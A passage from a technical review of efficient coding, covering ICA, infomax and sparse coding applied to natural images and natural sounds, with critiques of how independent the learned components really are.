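Bell and Sejnowski used infomax rather than maximizing kurtosis directly. They had already used it to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*. Each response u passes through the logistic function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm then adjusts W to maximize the joint entropy of the outputs y.

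The joint entropy of the outputs is the sum of their separate entropies minus a term for their dependence. An output between 0 and 1 has the greatest entropy when all its values are equally likely, which happens when the logistic function matches the cumulative distribution of the response u. If every response has that distribution, the joint entropy is highest when the responses are independent.

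The learning rule is

ΔW ∝ (I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. On average, W stops changing when the mean of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is 1 for i = j and 0 for every pair of different filters. The factor 2y − 1 equals tanh(u/2), which begins u/2 − u³/24 + …, so the condition involves averages such as that of uᵢ³uⱼ as well as correlations. These are the higher-order statistics that whitening ignores. Independent responses with mean zero satisfy the condition for every pair.

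Infomax is also a form of maximum likelihood, which chooses the W that makes the observed patches most probable under a model. If the coefficients are independent and each has density f, the log-likelihood of a patch is

log |det W| + Σᵢ log f(uᵢ).

If f is the slope of the logistic function, the average of this expression differs from the joint entropy of the outputs only by the entropy of the patches, which does not depend on W. *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997) credits Cardoso with this argument. The slope, e⁻ᵘ/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)², is a density with exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Infomax with the logistic function therefore fits the model x = As under a heavy-tailed prior. Olshausen and Field's penalty does much the same, but infomax has as many basis functions as pixels and no reconstruction error.

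According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the prior only has to be right about whether each source is more or less peaked than a Gaussian, but a mistake about that gives completely wrong results. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that assuming heavy-tailed sources is a limitation. They write that an ICA algorithm without this assumption finds a few components of low kurtosis in photographs, though most are heavy-tailed.

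### 144 filters from four photographs

Bell and Sejnowski took four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects, converted them to grey levels from 0 to 255, and cut out 17,595 patches. They whitened the patches symmetrically and passed through the set 30 times, updating W after every 50 patches. Training took two hours on a 1990s workstation. Random starting weights gave qualitatively similar filters, as did unwhitened patches, although learning was much slower.

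In the conference version of the study, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski sorted the 144 filters by shape. One measured average brightness, 106 were oriented, and 37 were small checkerboards. Of the oriented filters, 37 were vertical, 34 horizontal and 35 diagonal. They then applied all three whitening transforms to the original patches and averaged the excess kurtosis over each transform's 144 filters.

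| Transform | Typical filter | Mean excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Grating across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | Single pixel minus its surroundings | 4.5 |
| ICA | Small oriented edge | 10.04 |

All three transforms gave heavy-tailed responses, with histograms close to a Laplace distribution. The ICA histogram had a sharper peak and longer tails than the others. Even the responses of the PCA gratings, which do not localize edges, had an excess kurtosis above 3, the value for a Laplace distribution.

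To check independence, Bell and Sejnowski made a two-dimensional histogram of the responses for each pair of filters and averaged the logarithms of these histograms over all pairs. They compared the result with the product of the one-dimensional histograms, which the joint histogram would equal if the responses were independent. For two Laplace variables, the product is proportional to exp(−|u₁| − |u₂|), so its contours are diamonds on which |u₁| + |u₂| is constant. Only the ICA responses had a joint histogram that reproduced the diamond shape well.

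This shows that pairs of ICA responses are closer to independent than pairs of PCA responses. But Bell and Sejnowski judged the match by eye and reported no measure of the remaining dependence. Averaging over all pairs could also hide a strong dependence in a few, such as pairs of neighbouring filters with the same orientation.

### Preprocessing and the shape of the filters

Calling the results "edges" makes them sound more like Olshausen and Field's than they were. Most of the filters had high spatial frequencies, and the ICA basis functions for the original photographs were oriented but spread over the whole patch. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the basis functions became localized Gabor-like patches of several sizes, similar to those in the 1996 study. They concluded that preprocessing accounted for part of the difference.

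Bell and Sejnowski objected to removing the highest frequencies, which Olshausen's filter had done. They argued that the finest details can show exactly where a sharp edge lies, and that the statistics of an image don't distinguish signal from noise.

In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) analysed 18 by 18 pixel patches with an ICA algorithm that searches for extremes of kurtosis. When they kept all 324 principal components, about 30% of the filters were unoriented and only a few pixels wide. Checkerboards made up a similar share of Bell and Sejnowski's filters (37 of 144, or 26%). Van Hateren and van der Schaaf treated the unoriented filters as artefacts of the pixel grid. When they kept only the 240 strongest components, all the filters were oriented.

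The pixel grid also affected the oriented filters. Many were exactly horizontal or vertical, and horizons and tree trunks in the photographs can explain at most some of these. When van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, so that no direction was more common than another in the scenes, a smaller excess of horizontal and vertical filters remained.

### A larger image set and measured neurons

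Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had 4,212 calibrated photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. Each run of ICA used the logarithm of the light intensities in 120,000 patches from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs. This was a larger sample than Bell and Sejnowski's, which matters because estimates of higher-order statistics need many patches. They repeated the analysis on dozens of subsets, and checked it on frames from television broadcasts, with similar results. Their algorithm could have found directions of unusually low or high kurtosis, but it found only high ones.

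They compared the filters with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. The distributions of frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and aspect ratio did not differ significantly, but the distributions of preferred spatial frequency were very different (p far below 0.001). Simple cells cover a wide range of scales, while nearly all the ICA filters were close to the finest scale that the pixels allowed.

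The four matches are weaker evidence than they may appear. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread between image subsets as the error of the ICA results, which makes a significant difference harder to find. They also rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells, so only the shape of the length distribution is a prediction. They thought that adding time was the most likely way to fix the mismatch, because a preliminary analysis of video had produced many filters with low spatial frequencies.

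The filters also varied with the subject of the photographs. A set that mostly showed grass and reeds beside water gave visibly different components from a set taken inside a wood. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf inferred that a large and varied collection has more independent components than a patch has dimensions. Ordinary ICA cannot represent such a collection fully, because it returns at most one component per dimension.

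### Baddeley's objection to maximizing kurtosis

In 1996, Baddeley argued that high kurtosis is a poor guide to interesting structure. Contrast varies from place to place in a photograph, and this alone can make filter responses heavy-tailed, as in a scale mixture. Among the filters Baddeley tested, the one with the highest kurtosis subtracted one pixel from its neighbour. It also had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio and looked nothing like a neuron's receptive field.

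Bell and Sejnowski's figures fit the first part of this argument. An equal mixture of ten independent responses, each with an excess kurtosis of 10, would have an excess kurtosis of 1. Each PCA filter covers the whole patch and so mixes many ICA responses, yet the average for the PCA filters was 3.74. Shared changes in contrast would explain why mixing lowers the kurtosis so little.

Differences in contrast between patches cannot alone explain why ICA reached a kurtosis of 10.04. If the patches were Gaussian noise that differed only in overall contrast, every whitening filter would have the same kurtosis. ICA must also respond to edges, or to contrast that varies within a patch. Variation within a patch could account for the two-pixel filter, because it favours small filters over large ones, which average over regions of high and low contrast.

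Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their results partly supported Baddeley, because the filters with the highest kurtosis were mostly very thin edge detectors. They doubted that this made the filters unrealistic, since thin filters are small, so more are needed to cover a patch, and random 12 by 12 patches are a poor imitation of how moving eyes sample a scene. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf considered whether Baddeley's point explained their own shortage of coarse filters. They noted that infomax, a different algorithm, had the same shortage, although it also favours heavy tails.

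### How much Gabor-like filters reveal

Sparse coding, infomax and kurtosis maximization all lead to similar filters. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, traced this to a learning rule that the methods share. For a single filter w of fixed length, the rule is

Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx).

Each weight changes in proportion to its input times a function f of the filter's response. Such rules are called Hebbian, after the idea that connections strengthen when the cells at both ends are active together. The rule moves the weights towards values that maximize the average of F(wᵀx), where f is the slope of F. Setting f(u) = u³ maximizes the average fourth power of the response, which for white data amounts to maximizing kurtosis. A falling S-shaped curve, such as −tanh(u), corresponds to infomax. Sparse coding with one unit gives a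 function that is zero up to a threshold and then rises, and its exact shape depends on the penalty.

Brito and Gerstner trained single filters on whitened 16 by 16 patches with ten different functions. Seven of them, including those for infomax, kurtosis and two kinds of sparse coding, produced localized, oriented filters. With their signs reversed, these seven functions produced random patterns. A linear function produced no structured filter, because all filters of the same length have the same response variance on white data. The other two functions, which treat positive and negative responses alike, produced localized filters without an orientation.

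They predicted which functions F would work by comparing the average of F for a Laplace variable with its average for a Gaussian of equal variance. For F(u) = u⁴ and variance 1, the averages are 6 and 3, so maximizing F favours heavy tails. For F(u) = |u|, they are 0.71 and 0.80, so maximizing −F favours heavy tails. In general, either F or −F works, so about half of all functions favour heavy-tailed responses. Localized, oriented filters have the heaviest-tailed responses to photographs.

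A Gabor-like filter is therefore evidence that a learning process favours heavy-tailed responses, but poor evidence for any particular objective. It does not show that the assumed prior was right, since different priors lead to nearly the same filters. Brito and Gerstner also found that a single filter can become localized without an overcomplete basis or sparse activity. Competition among many filters spreads them over different positions and orientations.

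Preprocessing and the number of filters made more difference than the choice of f. Brito and Gerstner repeated the training with Olshausen and Field's preprocessing filter. That filter offsets an amplitude that falls as 1/frequency, but amplitude in these photographs fell more steeply, with an exponent of about 1.2, so some correlation remained. Small networks then learned patterns that covered most of the patch and resembled principal components. In a network of 1,000 units, competition led many filters to learn smaller, more localized patterns instead.

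Whitening is not the only way to prevent correlations from dominating. De Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, added a term that weakens connections in proportion to input times output, with a strength that follows the average squared output. For a unit with output y, which is zero whenever wᵀx is negative, the rule becomes

Δw ∝ xy² − ⟨y²⟩xy.

The added term cancels the effect of variances and correlations, so the rule maximizes the average of (y/σ)³, where σ is the root mean square of the output. De Brito and Gerstner tested it on 60 artificial inputs. Twenty shared a sparse signal, 20 shared a Gaussian signal with a standard deviation 1.2 times as large, and the rest carried weak independent noise. Their rule found the sparse signal, while a rule that only limited the length of w found the Gaussian one. In a simulation with spiking neurons, individual units also learned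 localized, oriented filters from photographs without whitening or competition.

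## Lewicki's efficient codes for natural sounds

In 2002 Michael Lewicki used ICA to find efficient codes for short windows of natural sound. The length of the resulting filters depended on whether the recordings contained environmental sounds, animal vocalizations or speech. By contrast, photographs of quite different scenes had mostly led to small oriented filters.

### Bandwidth, sharpness and duration

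A filter for sound responds most strongly at one frequency, its centre frequency. Its bandwidth is the width of the frequency range around the centre where the power of the response stays above a tenth of its peak (within 10 decibels). Sharpness, written Q, is the centre frequency divided by the bandwidth. A filter centred on 4,000 Hz with a bandwidth of 500 Hz has a Q of 8.

No filter can be both very brief and very sharply tuned. Two tones that differ by 500 Hz start in step, fall out of step and come back into step after 2 ms, so a filter that lasts much less than 2 ms responds to both in nearly the same way. Gabor functions achieve the best compromise that mathematics allows. If σ is the standard deviation in time of a Gabor function's squared envelope, its bandwidth is

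Δf ≈ 0.34/σ,

so halving the duration doubles the bandwidth.

A set of filters can divide up the range of frequencies in different ways within this limit. In the sets that ICA finds, Q usually rises with centre frequency f roughly as a power law, Q = Q₀(f/f₀)ᵏ. The exponent k is the slope of the line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Deloche (2020), in *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech*, notes that the lines for various kinds of speech mostly cross near a Q of 2 at 1,000 Hz, which leaves k as the main difference between them. From that starting point, filters centred on 4,000 Hz would have these properties:

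| Slope k | Q | Bandwidth | Duration σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 Hz | 0.17 ms |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 707 Hz | 0.48 ms |
| 1 | 8 | 500 Hz | 0.68 ms |

At k = 0, bandwidth grows in proportion to frequency, and every filter is a squeezed or stretched copy of the same shape, as in a wavelet transform. At k = 1, all filters have the same bandwidth and duration, as in a Fourier transform of successive windows. The intermediate value, 0.75, is the slope Deloche found best for English speech.

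### Three kinds of sound and a mixture

Lewicki cut the recordings into windows of 128 samples, about 8 ms each, and used ICA to find 128 filters, each with 128 weights that could take any values. Environmental sounds, such as breaking branches and dripping water, gave short, wavelet-like filters. Animal vocalizations gave long, Fourier-like ones, and the filters for speech fell in between. One explanation is that speech combines both kinds of sound. *The Efficient Coding of Speech* (Guevara Erra and Gervain, 2016) compares a consonant such as *t*, which is abrupt and noisy, to a snapping twig, and a vowel, which is longer and harmonic, to an animal's call.

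The preference for heavy-tailed responses explains the difference in shape. A snapping twig releases its energy in an instant, across many frequencies, so a brief filter responds strongly in a few windows and weakly in the rest. A call's energy lasts throughout the window but lies at a few frequencies, which only a long filter can isolate. Deloche tested this reasoning on artificial noise, using fixed sets of Gabor functions instead of ICA. Brief bursts of noise gave the lowest slopes, and noise in a narrow frequency band gave the highest.

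Three controls show that the algorithm alone did not determine the results. Sparse noise, in which a few samples are large and the rest are near zero, gave impulses, filters that each pick out one sample. This is correct because the samples of such noise are its independent components. Recordings of a single speaker gave filters tuned to the harmonics of that voice instead of to speech in general. PCA did not produce the same filters as ICA, because its components are close to waves that fill the window, as they are for photographs.

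Lewicki compared the filters with measurements of the cat's auditory nerve, whose fibres are each tuned to a band of frequencies. The fibres' tuning gets sharper as frequency rises, and filters learned from a mixture of two parts environmental sounds to one part vocalizations matched this trend best. Neither type of sound alone reproduced it. Filters learned from speech resembled those learned from the mixture, which suggested that speech evolved to make use of an ear already adapted to other sounds.

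The mixture's match to the auditory nerve is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody had measured the proportion of twig sounds to animal calls in a cat's surroundings. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, point out that recorded sounds agreed well with the nerve only after researchers adjusted the proportions of three types of sound, which amounts to fitting two free parameters. They consider speech a more principled choice because it has no such parameters, and they doubt that anyone can define the relevant collection of natural sounds without first looking at the neural data. The learned code depends heavily on which sounds the researcher samples.

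### Speech in other languages

Lewicki used about four minutes of speech, all of it in American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, repeated the analysis on about ten minutes of speech from each of 15 other languages, including Mandarin, Xhosa, Tahitian and Greek. In every language, the filters' sharpness rose with frequency, at slopes that Stilp and Assgari judged highly comparable to those of the cat's nerve fibres. In several languages, the filters were somewhat sharper than the fibres at every frequency. Stilp and Assgari connect this with evidence that human hearing is more sharply tuned than cat hearing.

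They compared the lines by eye, and many of the samples were narrow. Five of the languages, including Swedish, had only one speaker each. The slope for Swedish was notably steeper than the others, and Lewicki's control with one speaker makes the lack of other speakers a plausible cause. Having few speakers is a less plausible explanation for Urhobo, a Nigerian language whose filters scattered widely around the line, because its sample had five speakers, as many as Norwegian and Yeyi.

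Guevara Erra and Gervain looked instead for differences between languages. They used sentences of similar meaning and length from seven languages, with four women reading in each language. Spanish had the steepest slope and Marathi the shallowest, and they found a strong effect of language in an analysis of covariance. That analysis tested whether filters at the same frequency differ in sharpness between languages, not whether the slopes differ.

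The slopes were lower in languages where vowels take up more of the speaking time (a correlation of −0.84). If vowels acted like animal calls, the correlation should have been positive, so Guevara Erra and Gervain suspected the consonants. They tested this with resynthesized speech in which every vowel was an *a*. When every consonant was an *s*, the slopes rose in all four languages they tried. When one consonant stood in for each class, such as *t* for all stops, the slope barely changed in Dutch and rose somewhat in Japanese. The classes of consonants therefore seem to matter most, perhaps because some are much more abrupt than others.

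Deloche found that the best slope varies widely even within a single consonant. For stops such as *t* and *k*, it is near its minimum during the initial burst and rises towards 1 in the breathy noise that follows. Vowels cluster around 0.6, and *s* lies above 1. A slope of 0.75 is therefore a compromise among sounds that are best described by different filters. For speech as a whole, though, the choice of slope has little effect on sparseness. Deloche scored each set of Gabor functions by the average sum of absolute responses, which is lower for a sparser description of the same sounds, and the best set scored only 1% lower than the worst.

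### Kernels placed at any time

Fixed windows distort the code. A click may straddle two windows, and a click in the middle of a window needs a different short filter from one near the end, so ICA has to return many copies of the same filter at different positions. It also has to cover all frequencies up to 8,000 Hz with 128 filters. The octave from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz takes about 64 of them because it spans half that range, while the octave from 500 to 1,000 Hz gets about eight. Auditory nerve fibres are spread more evenly over octaves.

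Smith and Lewicki removed the windows. They published the full account in 2006, but the method was already in a paper from 2004, *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*. It describes a whole recording as

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sₘᵢ φₘ(t − τₘᵢ) + noise.

Each φₘ is a kernel, a basis function that can begin at any moment. The i-th use of kernel m has its own starting time τₘᵢ and coefficient sₘᵢ. If a click comes 3 ms later, the same kernel can represent it with τ increased by 3 ms.

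Matching pursuit finds the times and coefficients. It compares every kernel with the recording at every position, picks the best match, records its time and coefficient, and subtracts the scaled kernel from the recording. It repeats this on what is left until the best remaining coefficient falls below a threshold. Between encodings, each kernel changes in the direction of the error left at the times it was used, much as in Olshausen and Field's learning rule. Kernels can also grow or shrink at the ends.

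Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on single sentences of English, starting each from 100 samples of random noise. The initial threshold left an error of about 6% of the power. The kernels became waves that start abruptly and fade gradually, like the sound of a struck or plucked object and the filters of auditory nerve fibres. The correlation with a measured cat filter was above 0.8 for 25 of the kernels and above 0.5 for the other five. Smith and Lewicki chose the closest filter from a large set of recordings and aligned the phases by hand, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. The relationship between bandwidth and centre frequency across all the kernels also followed the cat data, and this comparison needed no such matching.

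Smith and Lewicki also measured how many bits their code needs. Between 10,000 and 20,000 bits per second, it reproduced speech with about twice the fidelity of a Fourier or wavelet code, but above 60,000 bits per second, those codes did much better. They suggest that their kernels may not suit very quiet sounds. A few events seem to capture most of a speech sound, while the faint remainder needs many more kernels with small coefficients. The coefficients are zero at most times because of the threshold.

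According to Dodds and DeWeese, the kernels in the 2006 paper also resembled the cat's filters and covered time and frequency in a similar way. Speech alone gave as good a fit as the best combination of other recorded sounds. The fit therefore still depended on the choice of sounds after the change from windows to kernels.

### Soft sounds and slow changes in loudness

Attias and Schreiner, in *Temporal Low-Order Statistics of Natural Sounds*, used a fixed bank of filters, usually an eighth of an octave wide, whereas the filters above were found by searching for sparse or independent responses. They passed recordings through the bank and measured the amplitude in each band, which is the height of the slowly varying envelope around the rapid oscillation. They used 15 minutes of each of eight kinds of sound, including speech, birdsong, wolf cries, environmental sounds and symphonic music.

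One formula fitted the distribution of the amplitude x for all of them:

p(x) ∝ e^(−γx) / (b² + x²)^(β/2).

The constants γ, b and β varied from one kind of sound to another, and some recordings needed a mixture of two such curves. For Gaussian noise, the density is proportional to x·e^(−λx²), which is zero at x = 0 and falls much faster at large x. Natural sounds therefore have more very soft and very loud moments than Gaussian noise of the same power. In the simplest case, β = 0, the amplitude is below a tenth of its root mean square 13% of the time, compared with 1% for Gaussian noise. It exceeds three times the root mean square 1.4% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for Gaussian noise. Attias and Schreiner attribute natural sound's large range of loudness mainly to the many soft moments.

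An amplitude distribution of this kind makes filter responses heavy-tailed without any help from the shape of the filter. If the phase of the oscillation is random and independent of the amplitude, the excess kurtosis of the response is

1.5 · E[x⁴]/(E[x²])² − 3.

Excess kurtosis is zero for Gaussian noise and 6 for the exponential case. Baddeley's objection to kurtosis in photographs therefore also applies to sounds, with loudness in place of contrast.

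Loudness also varies slowly. When Attias and Schreiner averaged the amplitude over increasingly long stretches, from 0.75 to 150 ms, its distribution kept its shape. By the central limit theorem, averages of independent values would have approached a Gaussian. The power spectrum of the log amplitude showed correlations lasting a few hundred milliseconds, many times the length of Lewicki's windows. The statistics were also almost identical in every frequency band of a given collection of sounds. Attias and Schreiner compare this to the translation invariance of images.

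### Speech compared with photographs

Sound fits the linear model better than images do in one respect. As Dodds and DeWeese observe, the waveforms of two sounds add, whereas an object hides what is behind it. But their comparison used the logarithms of spectrograms, which are tables of the power at each frequency and time. It loses this advantage because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

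They prepared both kinds of data as similarly as they could. Each piece of speech covered 216 ms and had 6,400 values, as did each 80 by 80 pixel patch of a photograph. They reduced both to 200 principal components, whitened them, and fitted sparse coding models with 200 basis functions and then with 2,000. Their measure of sparseness for a coefficient y with mean zero was

S = √(2/π) − E|y| / √E[y²].

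It is zero for a Gaussian and about 0.09 for a Laplace variable.

With 200 basis functions, almost all the coefficients for photographs had roughly Laplace distributions with similar scores. The scores for speech covered a much wider range and formed clusters. The sparsest basis functions for speech were stacks of harmonics and abrupt onsets, whose coefficients had a sharp peak at zero and a long, flat tail on one side. As Dodds and DeWeese put it, harmonic stacks appear "at a wide range of volumes or not at all". These coefficients come closer to being mostly zero than those for photographs do.

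The coefficients for speech have a one-sided tail, whereas those for photographs were nearly symmetric. Speech often has energy at regular multiples of a base frequency, but it hardly ever consists of noise with gaps at those multiples. Its sounds also start suddenly and fade slowly. Representing speech therefore does not require positive and negative coefficients equally, even in a model that allows both.

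With 2,000 basis functions, individual coefficients had higher sparseness scores over the whole collection for photographs than for speech, but the set of coefficients for a single input was typically sparser for speech. These two kinds of sparseness can differ because coefficients that are each rarely active can still be active together. The difference within single inputs was clear in the medians but small in the means, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The fraction of inputs for which a coefficient was exactly zero had nearly the same distribution in the two models, and a threshold in the inference procedure produced these zeros.

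Preprocessing can change overall sparseness more than the choice between photographs and speech does. When Dodds and DeWeese used 16 by 16 patches with Olshausen and Field's whitening filter, even random filters had a median score of 0.13, above the value for a Laplace variable. With the preprocessing from their main comparison, the median for random filters was 0.025 for photographs and 0.008 for speech. Dodds and DeWeese warn that their ranking of overall sparseness depends on preprocessing. The greater variety and asymmetry for speech do not seem to depend on it.

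The algorithm also matters more for speech than for photographs. Dodds and DeWeese trained SAILnet, a sparse coding network of spiking units that updates each connection using only information available there. On photographs, it learned the same types of features as conventional sparse coding. On speech, it missed several types, including a localized checkerboard pattern. Allowing negative spikes recovered only some of them, and Dodds and DeWeese attribute the remaining difference to the local learning rules.

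### Dependence between features of sound

The coefficients in a sparse code for sounds depend on one another, even though sparse coding treats them as independent. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, give the example of a spoken vowel whose pitch wavers. Describing it takes many harmonic features, which rise and fall together. Młynarski and McDermott used this dependence to train a second layer.

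Młynarski and McDermott's model took as input a cochleagram, a spectrogram with frequency bands modelled on those of the inner ear. Its first layer had 128 kernels that could begin at any time, with sparse, nonnegative coefficients. Trained on speech, this layer learned single harmonics, stacks of harmonics, frequency sweeps and clicks. Trained on environmental sounds and animal calls, it learned hisses and noise-like patterns but no harmonic stacks. Młynarski and McDermott contrast this dependence on the training sounds with results for images, where sparse coding finds Gabor-like features fairly consistently.

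When they encoded white noise, different coefficients were uncorrelated over short times. For an owl's call, a hammer blow and a stretch of speech, the coefficients were strongly correlated, with a different pattern for each sound. Two recordings of the same word gave coefficients that followed similar courses but differed in detail. The second layer therefore describes how large each coefficient is likely to be and ignores its exact value. The model gives coefficient i at time t an exponential distribution with mean λᵢₜ, where

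log λᵢₜ = ρᵢ + Σⱼ (Bⱼᵢ ∗ vⱼ)ₜ.

The constant ρᵢ sets the usual size of the coefficient. Each Bⱼ is a pattern of increases and decreases over many first-layer features and a stretch of time, and vⱼ is the sparse activity of the second-layer unit that uses it. The symbol ∗ means that the pattern, like the kernels, can begin at any time. For example, a unit with positive entries for ten harmonic kernels makes large coefficients more likely for all ten at once, without fixing their values. The coefficients are independent only when the scales are known, as in a scale mixture where only some of the variables share a scale.

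Some of the 100 second-layer units grouped features with similar frequencies or rhythms. Many others had both positive and negative entries, so one group of features grew while another shrank. One unit responded positively to the beginning of voiced speech and negatively to its end. Another separated low-pitched from high-pitched voices, and others paired a harmonic sound with the absence of clicks. A single scale for overall loudness cannot produce these dependencies, because it would make all the features grow together. In pilot experiments, Młynarski and McDermott found that applying ordinary sparse coding a second time, to the coefficients, did not give comparable results.

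## How independent the components of images really are

ICA finds the linear coordinates that depend on one another least, but these may still be far from independent. Bell and Sejnowski checked theirs for independence by comparing histograms by eye. Other researchers measured the dependence in bits and found that oriented edge filters are only slightly more independent than almost any other set of uncorrelated filters. Much of the remaining dependence comes from local contrast, which raises or lowers many responses together.

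### Measuring dependence in bits

The multi-information of a set of responses y₁, …, yₙ is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

I(y) = Σₖ H(yₖ) − H(y).

The multi-information is zero if the responses are independent and positive otherwise. In the earlier example with two pixels and two coins, four patches occur equally often, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. Each pixel takes four values equally often, so its entropy is also 2 bits, and the multi-information of the pixels is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Each whitened coordinate is zero half of the time and 1.41 or −1.41 a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the multi-information falls to 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. Each coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so the multi-information of the coins is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. In this example, whitening removes half of the dependence and the final rotation removes the other half.

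The joint entropy of real patches is very hard to estimate, because no collection of photographs samples a space of 49 or more dimensions densely. Comparing two linear transforms does not require it. The responses y = Wx have a joint entropy of H(x) + log₂|det W|, so if every transform is scaled to have a determinant of 1 or −1, all have the same joint entropy. It then cancels when the multi-information of one set of responses is subtracted from that of another:

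I(y) − I(z) = Σₖ H(yₖ) − Σₖ H(zₖ).

The right-hand side needs only the distribution of one response at a time, which a few tens of thousands of patches determine well.

### How little ICA gains

Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, used this method on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. The comparison included PCA, symmetric whitening, a wavelet basis and random whitening, which applies an arbitrary rotation to the whitened data. Their basis functions had very different shapes, but all the decorrelating transforms came within 5% of one another. ICA's extra gain was always less than 2%.

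Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, added colour images and two further tests. They cut about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs of natural scenes around Bristol. To give ICA the best chance, they made it minimize the same entropy estimate they used for scoring. On grey patches, random whitening reduced the multi-information by 3.13 bits per component, and ICA reduced it by a further 0.08 bits. On colour patches, the figures were 4.07 and 0.13 bits. This extra reduction was only 2.4% of ICA's total on grey patches and 3.2% on colour patches, and PCA achieved nearly half of it without using higher-order statistics. The ICA filters were oriented and localized as usual. On larger patches, ICA's advantage was still about 3%.

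The gain can be this small even though Bell and Sejnowski found that ICA raised the mean excess kurtosis from 3.74 to 10.04, because the entropy of a response depends only weakly on how heavy its tails are. A Laplace variable has only 0.10 bits less entropy than a Gaussian of the same variance. Decorrelation saves far more, because two Gaussian pixels with a correlation of 0.9 have a multi-information of 1.2 bits, or 0.6 bits per pixel, and each pixel is correlated with many others. The random whitening filters also had roughly Laplace-distributed responses already, which left little for ICA to add.

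Eichhorn and colleagues' second test measured how well each transform models unseen patches. They used the average log-loss, which is lower when the model gives real patches a higher probability. Compared with random whitening, ICA lowered the log-loss by 0.09 bits per component on grey patches and 0.16 bits on colour patches. A much simpler model lowered it by 0.29 and 0.28 bits. The probability this model gives a whitened patch depends only on the length of the patch's vector, so the shapes of the filters make no difference. The model has two adjustable parameters, whereas the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000.

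In the third test, ICA did worse than PCA. Compression requires rounding the coefficients, and a rate-distortion curve shows the pixel error at each number of bits. For the same error, PCA needed up to 1 bit per component less than ICA. Rounding divides the space of patches into identical cells and replaces every patch by the centre of its cell. PCA's basis functions are orthogonal and give cubes, whereas ICA's are not and give slanted cells, whose corners are farther from the centre, so rounding causes larger errors. Eichhorn and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional Gaussian and two uncorrelated bases that used the same number of bits. The squared error was 0.42 with square cells and 0.99 with slanted ones.

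They also tested whether the ICA coefficients are independent by shuffling each filter's values among the patches, which preserves every coefficient's histogram but destroys any dependence between coefficients. They then converted the shuffled coefficients into the responses of random whitening filters. These responses were almost Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts for sums of many independent variables, whereas the real responses of the same filters stay close to a Laplace distribution. Shuffling would have made no difference if the coefficients had been independent, so the real coefficients must depend on one another.

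### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Lewicki and Olshausen reported in 1999 that their learned bases were 15–20% better than traditional ones. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the images in that study had already passed through a filter that removed much of the correlation between pixels. This makes any remaining gain look larger. For example, if a filter had removed nine tenths of the 3.13 bits that whitening saves on grey patches, ICA's extra 0.08 bits would make up about 20% of the remaining saving.

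Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski reported a gain of about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same data and found less than 5% for both. They could not explain the difference because the earlier papers did not make clear how the gain was estimated, but they warn that entropy estimates based on kurtosis easily exaggerate the gain.

These results measure how much dependence linear filters can remove, but the total dependence in photographs may be much larger. Estimates of the total disagree. Petrov and Zhaoping found that higher-order statistics contribute about a fifth as much redundancy as correlations do, but they considered only a few neighbouring pixels. Chandler and Field compared the distances between whole patches and found that higher-order statistics contribute more than correlations. Eichhorn and colleagues regard the question as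 open.

### Shared contrast

The remaining dependence is easy to see in pairs of filters. In *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (2001), Schwartz and Simoncelli applied two filters to a photograph, one rotated 45 degrees and shifted four pixels relative to the other. The responses were uncorrelated, because the average of one was near zero whatever the value of the other. But the spread of one response grew with the size of the other. Both filters responded strongly around high-contrast edges and weakly in smooth regions. Two sound filters, tuned to 2,000 and 2,840 Hz, showed the same pattern on recordings. The dependence was negligible for white noise, so the filters alone did not cause it. It also appeared with filters optimized for independence.

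A scale mixture reproduces this behaviour. Let g₁ and g₂ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let the squared scale q be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The responses are

y₁ = √q · g₁ and y₂ = √q · g₂.

This is the earlier example with a scale of 1 or 3, adjusted so that each response has variance 1. The low value of q stands for a smooth region and the high value for a high-contrast region.

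The average of q is 1 and the average of q² is (0.04 + 3.24)/2 = 1.64. Because the fourth moment of g₁ is 3, the excess kurtosis of y₁ is 3 · 1.64 − 3 = 1.92. As before, the responses are uncorrelated because their signs are independent, but their squares are correlated. The average of y₁²y₂² is 1.64, so the covariance of the squares is 0.64. Each square has a variance of 3 · 1.64 − 1 = 3.92, so their correlation is 0.64/3.92 ≈ 0.16.

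In this example, the spread of y₂ also changes with y₁. If y₁ is 0, the low scale is three times as likely as the high one, and the variance of y₂ is 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 1.8 = 0.6. If y₁ is 2, the scale is almost certainly the high one, and the variance of y₂ is about 1.8.

ICA cannot remove this dependence. For a given q, the joint density of the two responses is

exp(−(y₁² + y₂²)/2q) / (2πq),

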